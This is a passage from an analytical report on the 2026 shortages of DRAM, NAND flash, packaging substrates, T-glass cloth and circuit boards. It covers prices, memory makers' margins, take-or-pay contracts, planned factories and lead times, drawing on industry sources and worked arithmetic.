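| October–December 2025 | 18–23% | Not available | $53.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% | 55–60% | $97.0 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% | 70–75% | $154.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% | 10–15% | $192.6 billion |

Compounding the midpoints of the ranges gives a price in the third quarter of 2026 that is 4.3 times its level a year earlier. DRAM revenue rose about 4.7-fold over the same period, which is fairly consistent with that price increase because suppliers were also shipping somewhat more memory.

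Other estimates are much higher. In October 2026, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) listed rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, which TrendForce had taken from press reports. These are hard to accept as market averages because DRAM revenue grew by 59.5% in the second quarter, partly from increased shipments, so the average price must have risen by less than that. If HBM prices were flat and all other DRAM prices rose by 80%, HBM would have had to bring in more than a quarter of first-quarter revenue, or about $25 billion, to keep the average rise below 59.5%. By comparison, Epoch AI valued the HBM supply for chips sold in all of 2025 at $31.6 billion.

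The higher figures may describe particular products, or customers without the long-term agreements that limited prices for some buyers. Suppliers initially asked for larger increases than TrendForce had forecast for the third quarter. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported in July that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%, and more for server memory and server storage.

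TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter. The 47% figure would imply that DRAM shipments grew by about 8.5%, which fits TrendForce's description of modest growth.

Ordinary memory drove most of the increase that quarter. SK Hynix, whose sales included a larger proportion of HBM than its rivals' did, increased its DRAM revenue by 38%, compared with 63% at Samsung and 66% at Micron. Evertiq attributes SK Hynix's smaller price increase to HBM. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that sells older types of DRAM, increased its revenue by 68% because customers could no longer get enough DDR3 and DDR4 from the large suppliers.

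Price rises slowed in the third quarter of 2026 because phone and PC makers were buying less and could not afford much more. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* forecast that phone memory prices would rise by only 8–13%. Phone makers had accepted almost any price in the first half of the year, but had begun to haggle. North American cloud companies kept buying, and their extra orders for server modules were the main reason DRAM contract prices still rose.

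### NAND flash and server storage

NAND flash became scarce too. It is made on different production lines from DRAM, so moving DRAM wafers to HBM cannot by itself explain the shortage. NAND makers had also invested cautiously after the glut. TrendForce's *DRAM/NAND Flash 2026 Capex* (2025) describes spending on chips with more layers of memory cells and on hybrid bonding, a way of joining separately made wafers. Both can increase the storage on each wafer, but they take time to introduce.

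AI data centres store training data, copies of models and files that users upload on solid-state drives. Systems that answer users' questions can also save intermediate calculations on drives, which frees faster memory for other work. As this demand grew, NAND makers moved production towards server drives, leaving less for phones, memory cards and PCs.

TrendForce reported in July 2026 that phone storage had become easier to get because phone makers were ordering less. But prices of server drives were still rising, partly because some small, fast drives also contain DRAM and their makers could not get enough of it.

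But TrendForce also found that a CPU shortage was delaying complete servers, so buyers were accumulating drives while they waited.

### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on each part of their AI chips by multiplying the cost per chip by the number produced. HBM rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. It accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in annual spending between 2024 and 2025.

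The increase is more certain than its size. If only the HBM cost is uncertain, the likely range was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every component's cost is at the least favourable end of its range, these estimates widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap.

HBM's share of spending can rise without a price increase, because it depends on quantity as well as price. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accelerator has six HBM stacks at $300 each and $1,800 of other parts, so memory is half the cost. If a new model has eight stacks at the same price and the other parts still cost $1,800, memory's share rises to 57%. The amount of HBM per Nvidia chip did increase over these two years, doubling between the H200 and the B300.

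Epoch AI's figures also stop just as the price of ordinary DRAM began to climb, and they leave out the memory attached to CPUs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) covers more of the spending on memory, and estimates that DRAM and NAND will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose combined capital expenditure is forecast at more than $650 billion, that share would be over $300 billion. Such a sum is possible, since DRAM makers alone took in $444 billion in the first nine months of the year.

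TrendForce expects cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by 98% in 2026, but much of that growth will go towards higher memory prices. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $105 on everything except memory. If memory took $20 of the original $100, a share chosen for illustration, spending on everything else would rise from $80 to $105, or by 31%. Analysts who use capital expenditure to measure construction could therefore badly overestimate its growth when memory prices rise this much.

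### Who goes without

AI companies could get ordinary DRAM by outbidding phone and PC makers, as they had done earlier with logic wafers. In July 2026 TrendForce reported that suppliers were still delivering the quantities they had promised PC makers but were moving other capacity to servers. IDC, a market research firm, estimated in December that supply agreements and firm AI orders took up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

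Making fewer consumer devices would free only a limited amount of memory for AI companies. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 10% cut in device shipments would free about 11 billion gigabits, or about 3% of total DRAM demand in 2026. A 25% cut would free 7%, and a 50% cut would free 14%.

The gain is more significant for HBM than 3% suggests. Wafers for 11 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM could make about 2.8 to 3.7 billion gigabits of HBM, enough for 1.2 to 1.6 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, though memory makers would also need the equipment to stack the HBM. Chiam and colleagues thought suppliers had already planned for a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments, so a fall of that size would add nothing to the AI supply they expected.

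The actual decline will probably be within that range. In December, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and PC shipments by 13.9%, to 255 million. For 2027, it forecast further falls of 12.6% for phones, to 953 million, and 11.2% for PCs, to 227 million. That would make 2027 the first year since 2012 with fewer than a billion phones shipped, and the year with the fewest PCs shipped since 2005.

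The memory shortage has already hurt the phone and PC markets. Phone shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the first three quarters of the year, average PC prices rose by about 20% and shipments fell by 7%, as 驱动之家's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026) reports from IDC's data. The full-year PC forecast will be right only if shipments fall by about a third in the final quarter. A very weak quarter is plausible, because IDC expects average PC prices to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier.

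IDC has also revised the timing of the decline. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for 2026 than IDC did in December, but 72 million more phones shipped in 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a drop of only 6% in 2027.

The shortage hurts buyers of cheap phones most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That fall of about 353 million is larger than the expected fall in the whole market, so by IDC's figures, shipments of phones above $200 would grow by nearly 40 million. Some of these will be the same models at higher prices, such as a phone that cost $180 in 2025 and costs $220 in 2027.

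IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026, to $586, and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Part of the increase comes from higher prices and part from cheap phones dropping out of the average, so the average is a poor measure of what any one phone costs.

The losses will also be uneven across companies and regions. IDC expects Android phone shipments to fall by 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments by 2.8%. It forecasts a 20.1% drop in the Middle East and Africa, but only 4.5% in Western Europe, where more people buy expensive phones and pay for them in instalments.

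## Memory makers' margins, long-term contracts and new factories in 2026

Much of the extra money that cloud companies and phone makers paid for memory became profit for Micron, SK hynix and Samsung. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin of 84.6% for the quarter to 28 May 2026, up from 37.7% a year earlier. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) puts it at 87% in the following quarter. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 80 won on every 100 won of sales in the third quarter of 2026, after losing 67 won on every 100 in early 2023 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) gives the figures for Samsung's chip division.

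| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | March–May 2025 | $9.3 billion | 37.7% | 23.3% |
| Micron | March–May 2026 | $41.5 billion | 84.6% | 80.4% |
| Micron | June–August 2026 | $54.2 billion | 87% | Not available |
| SK hynix | July–September 2026 | About $79 billion | Not available | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | July–September 2026 | About $110 billion | Not available | 72% |

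Samsung's division also makes chips for other companies, which lowers its margin. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, reports that memory accounted for 140.7 trillion won of the division's 147.1 trillion won in sales. If the rest of the division broke even, memory's operating margin was about 76%. Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won in the same quarter, probably in part because memory was expensive.

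### Price and volume

Micron's revenue rose by 346% in the year to May 2026, but its cost of goods sold rose by only 10%, from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Higher prices can explain almost all of the increase in its margin. At Micron's earlier margin of 37.7%, a product that sells for $100 costs $62.30 to make. If the price rises to $400 and the cost stays the same, the margin becomes 84.4%, very close to what Micron reported. In TrendForce's data, contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 4.3-fold over a slightly later 12-month period.

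Micron said on its June call with analysts (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*) that DRAM prices had risen by a little over 60% since the previous quarter, while the number of bits it shipped had grown by only a few per cent. NAND prices rose by about 85%. In the next quarter, according to Evertiq, DRAM prices rose by less than 20% and shipments by about 5%, while NAND prices rose by about 30% and shipments by about 10%.

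Samsung's figures show a similar pattern. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, reports that its average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times the 2025 average. Its memory revenue in that period was 336.3 trillion won, compared with 104.1 trillion for all of 2025. Adjusted for the price increase, these figures imply that Samsung sold about 16% more memory per month than in 2025. This estimate is rough because the average price also rises when Samsung sells more HBM. Samsung ran its memory lines for 100% of the available hours, so it could not have increased output much without new equipment or a better manufacturing process.

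### Why a high margin says little about the future

A margin of 85% is strong evidence of scarcity, because buyers who could get memory elsewhere would not pay more than six times what it costs to make. But memory makers also earned record profits in 2018 and high profits in 2022, both times shortly before prices collapsed.

Gross margin also becomes less sensitive to prices as it rises. If the $400 product in the example doubled in price to $800, its margin would rise only from 84% to 92%. If its price halved to $200, the margin would still be 69%, higher than Micron earned in any earlier boom. Prices could therefore fall a long way before the margin looked alarming, so analysts who want an early warning would do better to watch prices.

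Margins could also fall while the shortage continues, because production costs can rise. Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to increase as it sells more complex products and starts up new factories. For the quarter after August, it forecast revenue of $61.5 billion and a gross margin of about 86%, which implies that sales will rise 13% from the previous quarter and production costs will rise by roughly a fifth. Micron therefore seems to expect more of its growth to come from larger shipments or costlier products, and less from price increases.

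Micron's inventory showed no sign of a glut. The company held $8.6 billion of inventory in May 2026, only slightly more than nine months earlier. That was enough to cover 120 days of sales, measured at cost, or about half the level of early 2023. Micron said its DRAM inventory covered even fewer days. Its accounts do not include memory that customers have bought but not yet used.

### Ordinary DRAM becomes as profitable as HBM

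Micron reports results for four business units but doesn't publish a margin for HBM. Most of its HBM is probably in the Cloud Memory unit. The operating margins in the last column come from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

| Micron unit | March–May 2025 | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 46% | 78% | 76% |
| Core Data Center | 20% | 83% | 85% |
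| Mobile and Client | 15% | 86% | 88% |
| Automotive and Embedded | 11% | 75% | 79% |

Micron's Cloud Memory unit went from its most profitable to its least profitable in little more than a year. Mobile and Client, which sells memory for phones and PCs, had the highest margin in the latest quarter, although it was the only unit that shipped less memory than before. Demand for phones was weak, but phone makers had to pay prices that server buyers were willing to match. Figures in *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) imply that Micron's gross margin rose more steeply on NAND, from about 15% to 80% in a year, than on DRAM, from about 47% to 87%.

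HBM fell behind ordinary DRAM mainly because its prices change less often. Manufacturers tend to agree HBM prices and quantities a year ahead, while they renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. In an invented example, a wafer yields either 100 units of ordinary DRAM at $1 each or 33 units of HBM at $5 each, so it brings in $100 as ordinary DRAM or $165 as HBM. If the price of ordinary DRAM then rises to $4, its wafer brings in $400, and HBM would have to sell for just over $12 a unit to match it, before the extra expense of stacking and testing.

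A manufacturer that earns as much from server modules as from HBM has less reason to convert wafers to HBM, even if a shortage of HBM is delaying AI accelerators, which cannot use ordinary DRAM instead. In June an analyst from Cantor Fitzgerald asked Micron whether its HBM margins would stay below those on DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, declined to discuss prices for 2027. He said Micron was deliberately keeping its share of the HBM market close to its share of the DRAM market, because HBM uses so many wafers and Micron wanted to keep supplying its other customers.

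The incentive to make HBM has probably recovered somewhat since then. By the end of September Micron had agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM, at much higher prices. SK hynix had also finished its 2027 negotiations, and told analysts in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

Changes to customers' designs are better evidence of a shortage than customers' requests, which are unreliable for the reasons Lee and colleagues gave in their work on the bullwhip effect. According to 권 and 박, some customers were considering stacks of eight DRAM chips for the next generation, HBM4E, instead of the 12 in current HBM4 stacks. If each chip held the same amount, the chips in two 12-layer stacks would be enough for three eight-layer ones. SK hynix cited the possible change as proof that demand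 was overwhelming supply. High prices could also have persuaded customers to use less memory, but customers would be unlikely to give up performance if HBM were cheap and plentiful.

### What customers have signed

Memory makers have used the shortage to get commitments that buyers would once have refused. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 long-term agreements, with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry. The agreements typically run for five years, until the end of 2030, though those with the car industry generally last three. Together they covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume.

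Micron calls its long-term contracts "take-or-pay" agreements, which means a customer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it no longer wants the memory. In the largest agreements, the price follows the market between a floor and a ceiling. The price resets every quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. With a floor of $50 and a ceiling of $100, for example, the customer would pay $100 when the market price was $130, $70 when it was $70 and $50 when it was $30.

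Micron set the price ceiling for existing products at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. It has not published the floor price, but says it would yield a gross margin well above the best quarter of any previous boom. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that record margin in the low 60s. On the June call, Krish Sankar of the bank TD Cowen estimated that a 62% margin would correspond to a price of about $700 for a server memory module then selling for $1,500. Since Micron says its floor is higher than that, prices might have to fall by a third or a half before the floor took effect.

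The ceiling was partly a concession to large buyers, who had objected to rising prices. It will also make Micron's average prices harder to interpret. Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from sales with fixed prices, or with ceilings near mid-2026 levels, once it has signed all the agreements it plans. Its average price could then level off even as the shortage worsened.

Fourteen of the 16 agreements guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion in total. Timothy Arcuri of UBS pointed out that this was only about $20 billion a year, while Micron was forecasting $50 billion for the next quarter. Micron replied that the figure assumed minimum quantities and floor prices, and that it expected to sell much more. By the end of September it had 26 agreements, which it expected to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030.

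Customers also agreed to provide $22 billion as security in the first 16 agreements. About $18 billion was cash, and the rest was letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its client does not. The total security rose to $32 billion across 26 agreements. Micron may spend the cash as it likes but has to repay it, mostly in the second half of each agreement.

SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. It too requires deposits, and it says some customers want contracts longer than the usual five years. It also says DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that claim includes demand that customers are still negotiating as well as signed agreements. Samsung also has multi-year memory contracts with several international customers.

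### Whether deposits prevent double ordering

The contracts discourage double ordering because buyers can no longer cancel what they do not need. A cloud company that signed for the same memory with both Micron and SK hynix would have to pay for it twice. The $32 billion of deposits and guarantees is therefore much better evidence of demand than OpenAI's preliminary deals of 2025.

However, a deposit deters cancellation only up to a point. The $22 billion was roughly 22% of the minimum revenue under the first agreements. Suppose a customer has promised to buy 100 units at a floor price of $50, or $5,000 in total, and has deposited 22% of that, or $1,100. If the market price falls to $35, the customer could buy the same memory elsewhere for $3,500. Walking away would save it $1,500, which is more than the $1,100 deposit it would lose.

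Whether a customer would walk away depends on what else Micron could recover. Lichtenberg writes that customers who do so don't get their money back. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked about this on the call, Mark Murphy, Micron's finance chief, said only that the agreements were binding and that Micron held the cash while both sides carried them out. Micron could sue for the rest of the money, but it might prefer to negotiate a lower price rather than sue one of its largest customers.

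Contracts also can't correct forecasts that are honest but overlap, which C. C. Wei had noticed among TSMC's customers. If demand fell short, customers that kept to their contracts would receive memory they didn't need. They would stockpile or resell it, and buy less outside the agreements. Prices would fall on sales the agreements don't cover, which make up roughly 65% of Micron's revenue. Customers would bear more of the loss than in past gluts, much as Cisco did in 2001. The makers' own losses would come later, particularly because many of Micron's agreements expire together at the end of 2030, after most of its new factories have opened.

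The terms are therefore likely to discourage deliberate double ordering. If forecasts prove too optimistic, however, the terms will probably only delay the losses and share them out. Brian Chin, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, thinks the terms could soften future downturns, but he still lists too much new supply and overestimates of data-centre construction among the risks.

### Where new memory will come from

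Micron spent about $27 billion on factories and equipment in its 2026 financial year. In June analysts expected it to spend $45 billion in 2027, and Micron has since raised its plans. Samsung invested 52.8 trillion won, or about $40 billion, in its chip business in the first nine months of 2026, though this includes spending on factories that make processors for other companies.

| Maker and site | Planned timing | Product |
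|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, M15X, South Korea | Full capacity by the end of 2026 | DRAM for HBM4 |
| Micron, Singapore packaging plant | First half of 2027 | HBM stacks |
| Micron, first new factory in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 | DRAM |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | First large shipments in mid-2027 | DRAM |
| Micron, expansion in Japan | Second half of 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron, new factory in Singapore | Second half of 2028 | NAND |
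| Micron, second new factory in Idaho | Late 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron, first factory in New York | 2030 | DRAM |
| SK hynix, Yongin and M17, South Korea | In stages, according to demand | Depends on the equipment installed |

No wafer numbers have been published for these dates, so the best guide to the new factories' combined effect is an industry-wide forecast. Micron expects industry DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, about as fast as in 2026. At 22% a year, the industry would ship 49% more in 2028 than in 2026. The new factories will therefore help keep supply growing at its current rate but will not produce a surge.

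Micron says long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electricity are holding up new factories. Lack of money is not the cause, as Micron's capital expenditure was about 20% of its revenue in 2026, compared with nearly 40% in 2022. New manufacturing processes also increase bits per wafer by less than they used to, so the industry needs more cleanroom space for the same growth in output. Some manufacturers have taken that space from NAND production, which helps explain why NAND became scarce even though HBM does not use it.

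SK hynix is preparing for more demand without committing itself to more output. It is bringing forward construction of the building frames at Yongin and M17, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand appears. The frames take a long time to build but cost little compared with the machines that go inside. Building them early lets SK hynix skip the slowest part of the work if customers want more memory in 2028, and leaves it with some empty buildings rather than billions of dollars' worth of idle machines if they don't.

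This plan makes a glut less likely, although all three companies could still add too much capacity at once if they have empty buildings ready and respond to the same rise in memory orders. The plan could also prolong the shortage if SK hynix stops installing machines at the first sign of weaker prices. It also makes factory announcements a worse guide to supply, because a finished building at Yongin may contain little equipment. Orders for chipmaking machines would be a better guide.

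### CXMT

China's CXMT could add supply that the three largest makers do not control, and it could affect AI construction without selling HBM to Nvidia. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could use more of their wafers for servers and HBM if phone and PC makers bought more of their ordinary DRAM from CXMT. Extra Chinese output equal to 3% of world DRAM demand would free about as much memory as a 10% cut in device shipments, based on Chiam and colleagues' figures.

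CXMT's growth depends partly on politics. American export controls restrict the equipment it can buy for advanced DRAM, and some manufacturers may avoid Chinese memory in products for the American market. Lichtenberg lists faster expansion by Chinese makers as one of the risks to Micron's profits. Such an expansion would first affect the cheaper kinds of memory, where competition from CXMT had already encouraged the large manufacturers to withdraw.

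### Memory's share of cloud companies' spending

In August 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Bank of America's Vivek Arya gave a lower figure in June, about 35% of spending on AI infrastructure. The two estimates measure different kinds of spending, and memory prices rose between June and August. Arya described high memory prices as a possible "tax" on data-centre construction, since cloud companies can't use the money they spend on more expensive memory for anything else.

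The forecast that memory will take 68% of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027 is hard to believe. TrendForce expected their total capital expenditure to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 they spent in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027, that $100 would become $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. Spending on everything else, including processors, networks and buildings, would therefore fall by 9%, although TSMC expects even stronger demand for its chips that year.

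Memory spending would also have to rise by 117%. If cloud companies bought 22% more memory, in line with Micron's forecast for DRAM, average prices would have to rise by almost 80%. However, many of the largest buyers have contracts that cap prices at mid-2026 levels. Cloud companies could instead take a much larger share of the world's memory, but phone and PC makers can give up only a limited amount. The 68% forecast also predates a revision in November.

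## Packaging substrates, glass cloth and circuit boards in 2026

In 2026, buyers also struggled to get the packaging substrates under AI chips, the main circuit boards under the substrates, and the glass cloth that strengthens both.

### Inside a packaging substrate

A packaging substrate starts with a core, a stiff sheet of woven glass cloth set in resin, with copper on both faces. The manufacturer drills holes through the core, plates them with copper and presses a thin insulating film onto each side. A laser then burns tiny holes in the film, and copper plating fills the holes and forms wires on top. The manufacturer repeats the film, laser and plating steps until the substrate has enough layers.

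The insulating film in advanced substrates is usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle* describes Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for monosodium glutamate, as effectively the only commercial-scale producer. During an earlier shortage, *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (Wu and Mochizuki, 2021) called ABF substrates the latest bottleneck for carmakers and electronics companies.

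AI packages need much larger substrates than most chips do. According to *AI's Hidden Bottleneck* (Brown, 2026), the substrate of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has more than twice the area of its predecessor Hopper's, and Rubin's should be another 75% larger. A Rubin GPU would therefore need at least 3.5 times as much substrate area as a Hopper one. Its substrate also needs more layers to route more connections and supply more current.

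Larger substrates have lower yields, since one fault can ruin the whole piece. Suppose, with invented figures, that each layer of a small substrate has a 0.5% chance of a fatal fault. With ten layers, 95% of the substrates work. Doubling both the area and the number of layers creates 40 chances of a fault instead of ten, and the yield falls to 82%. Each substrate also needs four times as much layer area. After allowing for the extra failures, each good substrate takes more than four and a half times as much factory capacity.

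### Why AI packages need T-glass

Heat is another difficulty. Manufacturers solder the chips to the substrate at more than 200°C, and as the package cools, the silicon shrinks much less than the substrate's copper and resin. If the substrate shrinks by ten millionths of its length more than the silicon for each degree, the difference over 50 millimetres and 200 degrees is 0.1 millimetres, about the width of the solder bumps between them. This mismatch bends the package and can crack some of the joints. The mismatch is larger in wider packages, which is why SEMI and GNC (2026) call warping a major challenge as packages grow.

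Manufacturers reduce the bending by putting T-glass cloth in the core. T-glass expands about half as much as ordinary circuit-board glass when heated, and it restrains the resin and copper around it. But it melts at a higher temperature and is harder to draw into uniform fibres a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Weavers then have to make the yarn into very thin cloth with almost no flaws. Customers test a new supplier's cloth for months, because a defect might appear only after they have attached expensive chips.

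The Japanese company Nitto Boseki, or Nittobo, makes most of the world's T-glass. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) puts its share at about 90%, while Brown puts its share of the supply for ABF substrates at roughly 70%. Taiwanese companies are entering the market, but in April Brown wrote that they still had trouble with scale and yields. One of them, Taiwan Glass, is investing an extra NT$2 billion in low-expansion and low-loss cloth in 2026, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity* (2026). TrendForce reports that another, Nan Ya Plastics, expects to weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027. That will free weaving capacity at Nittobo, but Nittobo's furnaces will still make the T-glass yarn.

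Nittobo decided in 2024 to build furnaces in Taiwan. In 2025 it announced a ¥15 billion expansion at Fukushima, where new facilities should open in 2027, according to TrendForce. Its spending commitments in Japan and Taiwan have since reached ¥80 billion. TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* reports that the company expects its T-glass capacity to triple between the year to March 2026 and the year to March 2029. Its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough".

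He might be right because substrates are getting larger. If each GPU needs 75% more cloth, as the step from Blackwell to Rubin suggests, three times as much cloth is enough for only 1.7 times as many GPUs.

Substrates with a solid glass core could eventually remove the need for T-glass cloth. Solid glass is stiff and flat, and manufacturers can match its thermal expansion closely to silicon's. Several South Korean companies have built pilot lines (Evertiq, *AI pushes Asia's PCB makers upmarket, but materials hold them back*, 2026), but pilot lines produce far too little to supply millions of packages.

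### The boards under the packages

Circuit-board makers start with copper-clad laminate, which is glass cloth soaked in resin with copper foil bonded to it. They etch the foil into wires, press many sheets together, then drill holes and plate them to connect the layers.

AI servers need better materials than most electronics. Signals between AI chips change billions of times a second, and ordinary glass and resin absorb much of their energy, so board makers use low-loss glass and special resins. They also need very smooth copper foil, because fast signals travel along the surface of the metal and a rough surface wastes power. TrendForce estimates that Nittobo makes 60–70% of NER, a leading kind of low-loss glass.

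A typical board has about 12 layers, while boards for AI servers are moving to 40–60 or more, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). For the same area, a 48-layer board takes roughly four times as much glass, resin and copper as a 12-layer one. Brown describes boards more than 8 millimetres thick, with over 100,000 drilled holes and more than 130 manufacturing steps. Tungsten carbide, used in drilling and routing tools, is also in short supply (Evertiq, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin racks add to demand because they use boards in place of many internal cables.

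### Lead times in 2026

Waits for materials lengthened first. I-Connect007's *The Impact of the AI Boom on PCB and Raw Materials* describes materials that suppliers were rationing or whose lead times had grown from eight to 12 weeks to between 20 and 30. In June, Wang (2026) reported similar delays across the board industry in *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks*. In July, Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026) described a Chinese manufacturer that had almost no room for new orders before 2028. The longest waits in the table come from TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*, a November article that traces the origins of several of the figures.

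| Reported in 2026 | Product or supplier | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Standard laminate at ILFA, a German board maker | About four weeks, up from a few days | TechRadar |
| April | Laminate for AI boards | 24 weeks | Brown |
| April | Circuit boards, according to a Broadcom director | Six months, up from six weeks | TechRadar |
| June | Circuit boards and their materials | Over 20 weeks | Wang |
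| July | A large Chinese maker of AI boards | At least 17 months for orders after 10 July | Evertiq |
| October | One unnamed board maker | Up to 30 months for some orders | TechRadar |
| October | Another unnamed board maker | About two years, to late 2028 | TechRadar |
| November | Boards with many layers, according to an industry association | 16–20 weeks or more | Evertiq |

The figures in the table cover different products and suppliers, so they do not show how the average wait changed over time. The material alone makes a large difference. TStronic, a company that buys boards, advises customers that switching from the lowest-loss materials to ordinary heat-resistant laminate cuts delivery from six months to between six and ten weeks.

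The 30-month figure became widely known through a late-October Nikkei Asia article, which Tom's Hardware summarised under the headline *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*. TechRadar found that the figure came from one unnamed board maker and described some of its orders. The same company said lead times had doubled on a significant number of its products. Doubling Broadcom's original six-week lead time would make it 12 weeks, so a 30-month wait was probably an exception even for that supplier.

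Thirty months is an extreme figure, about 130 weeks and at least six times the industry association's range for boards with many layers. Since making a board takes weeks, the figure may describe the wait for the next free place on a production line that large customers have reserved. A week before the Nikkei article, S. C. Chien, chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese maker of substrates and boards, said that some key production equipment, rather than boards, took 30 months to arrive.

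Reports of order books full to 2030 also trace back to one company, a leading laminate supplier that plans to triple its capacity by 2028.

### How much of the demand is real

On 18 November 2026, the Global Electronics Association warned of shortages throughout the industry in an alert titled *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave*. According to Evertiq's account of the alert, orders for boards grew by 56.1% over the year to September and shipments by 13.3%. The association's *North American PCB Market Gains Momentum* reports that North American orders in May were 102.8% higher than a year earlier and that the book-to-bill ratio reached 1.60.

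Longer lead times can explain much of that gap. If the usual wait rose from six weeks to 18 during the year, customers had to order an extra 12 weeks' worth of boards to keep their production lines supplied, which adds 23% to a year's orders. Combined with 13.3% growth in use, orders would rise by about 39%, more than two-thirds of the reported increase, even if nobody stockpiled or ordered twice. However, the six-week starting figure is Broadcom's and may not be typical of the boards in the association's data.

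Suppliers have tried to discourage speculative orders. They increasingly ask for full or partial payment in advance, according to Evertiq's *AI infrastructure boom reshapes electronics supply chain, says in4ma* (2026). The research firm in4ma was unsure whether these payments would reduce the bullwhip effect, but they should at least make duplicate orders more expensive, as Micron's deposits do. The Global Electronics Association still advised manufacturers against double-booking and said advance buying could unwind in 2027.

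An article in Supply Chain Connect argues that the shortage cannot end as the last one did, with customers using up surplus stock, because factories use materials such as ABF and T-glass as they arrive. But factories also used the chips they bought in 2021, and buyers still ended up with too many. Companies can stockpile laminate and finished boards, or order more than they will need. The article's author works for Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor that benefits when customers buy early.

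### Expansion plans and profits

Makers of boards, substrates and their materials are spending heavily. The figures for Taiwanese companies come from Brown's April article, and those for Nittobo and Mitsui Kinzoku come from TrendForce and Evertiq.

| Company | Main product | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unimicron | Substrates and boards | Over NT$34 billion in 2026, raised from NT$25 billion; about 70% for ABF substrates |
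| Zhen Ding | Boards and substrates | Over NT$50 billion in 2026, up 60%; ten new factories |
| Compeq | Boards | Over NT$100 billion across 2025 and 2026 |
| Kinsus | Substrates | NT$23.5 billion over three years |
| Nittobo | Glass cloth | ¥80 billion; three times the T-glass capacity by the year to March 2029 |
| Co-Tech | Copper foil | Three times the capacity by 2027 |
| Mitsui Kinzoku | Copper foil | New Malaysian plant, starting in April 2031 |

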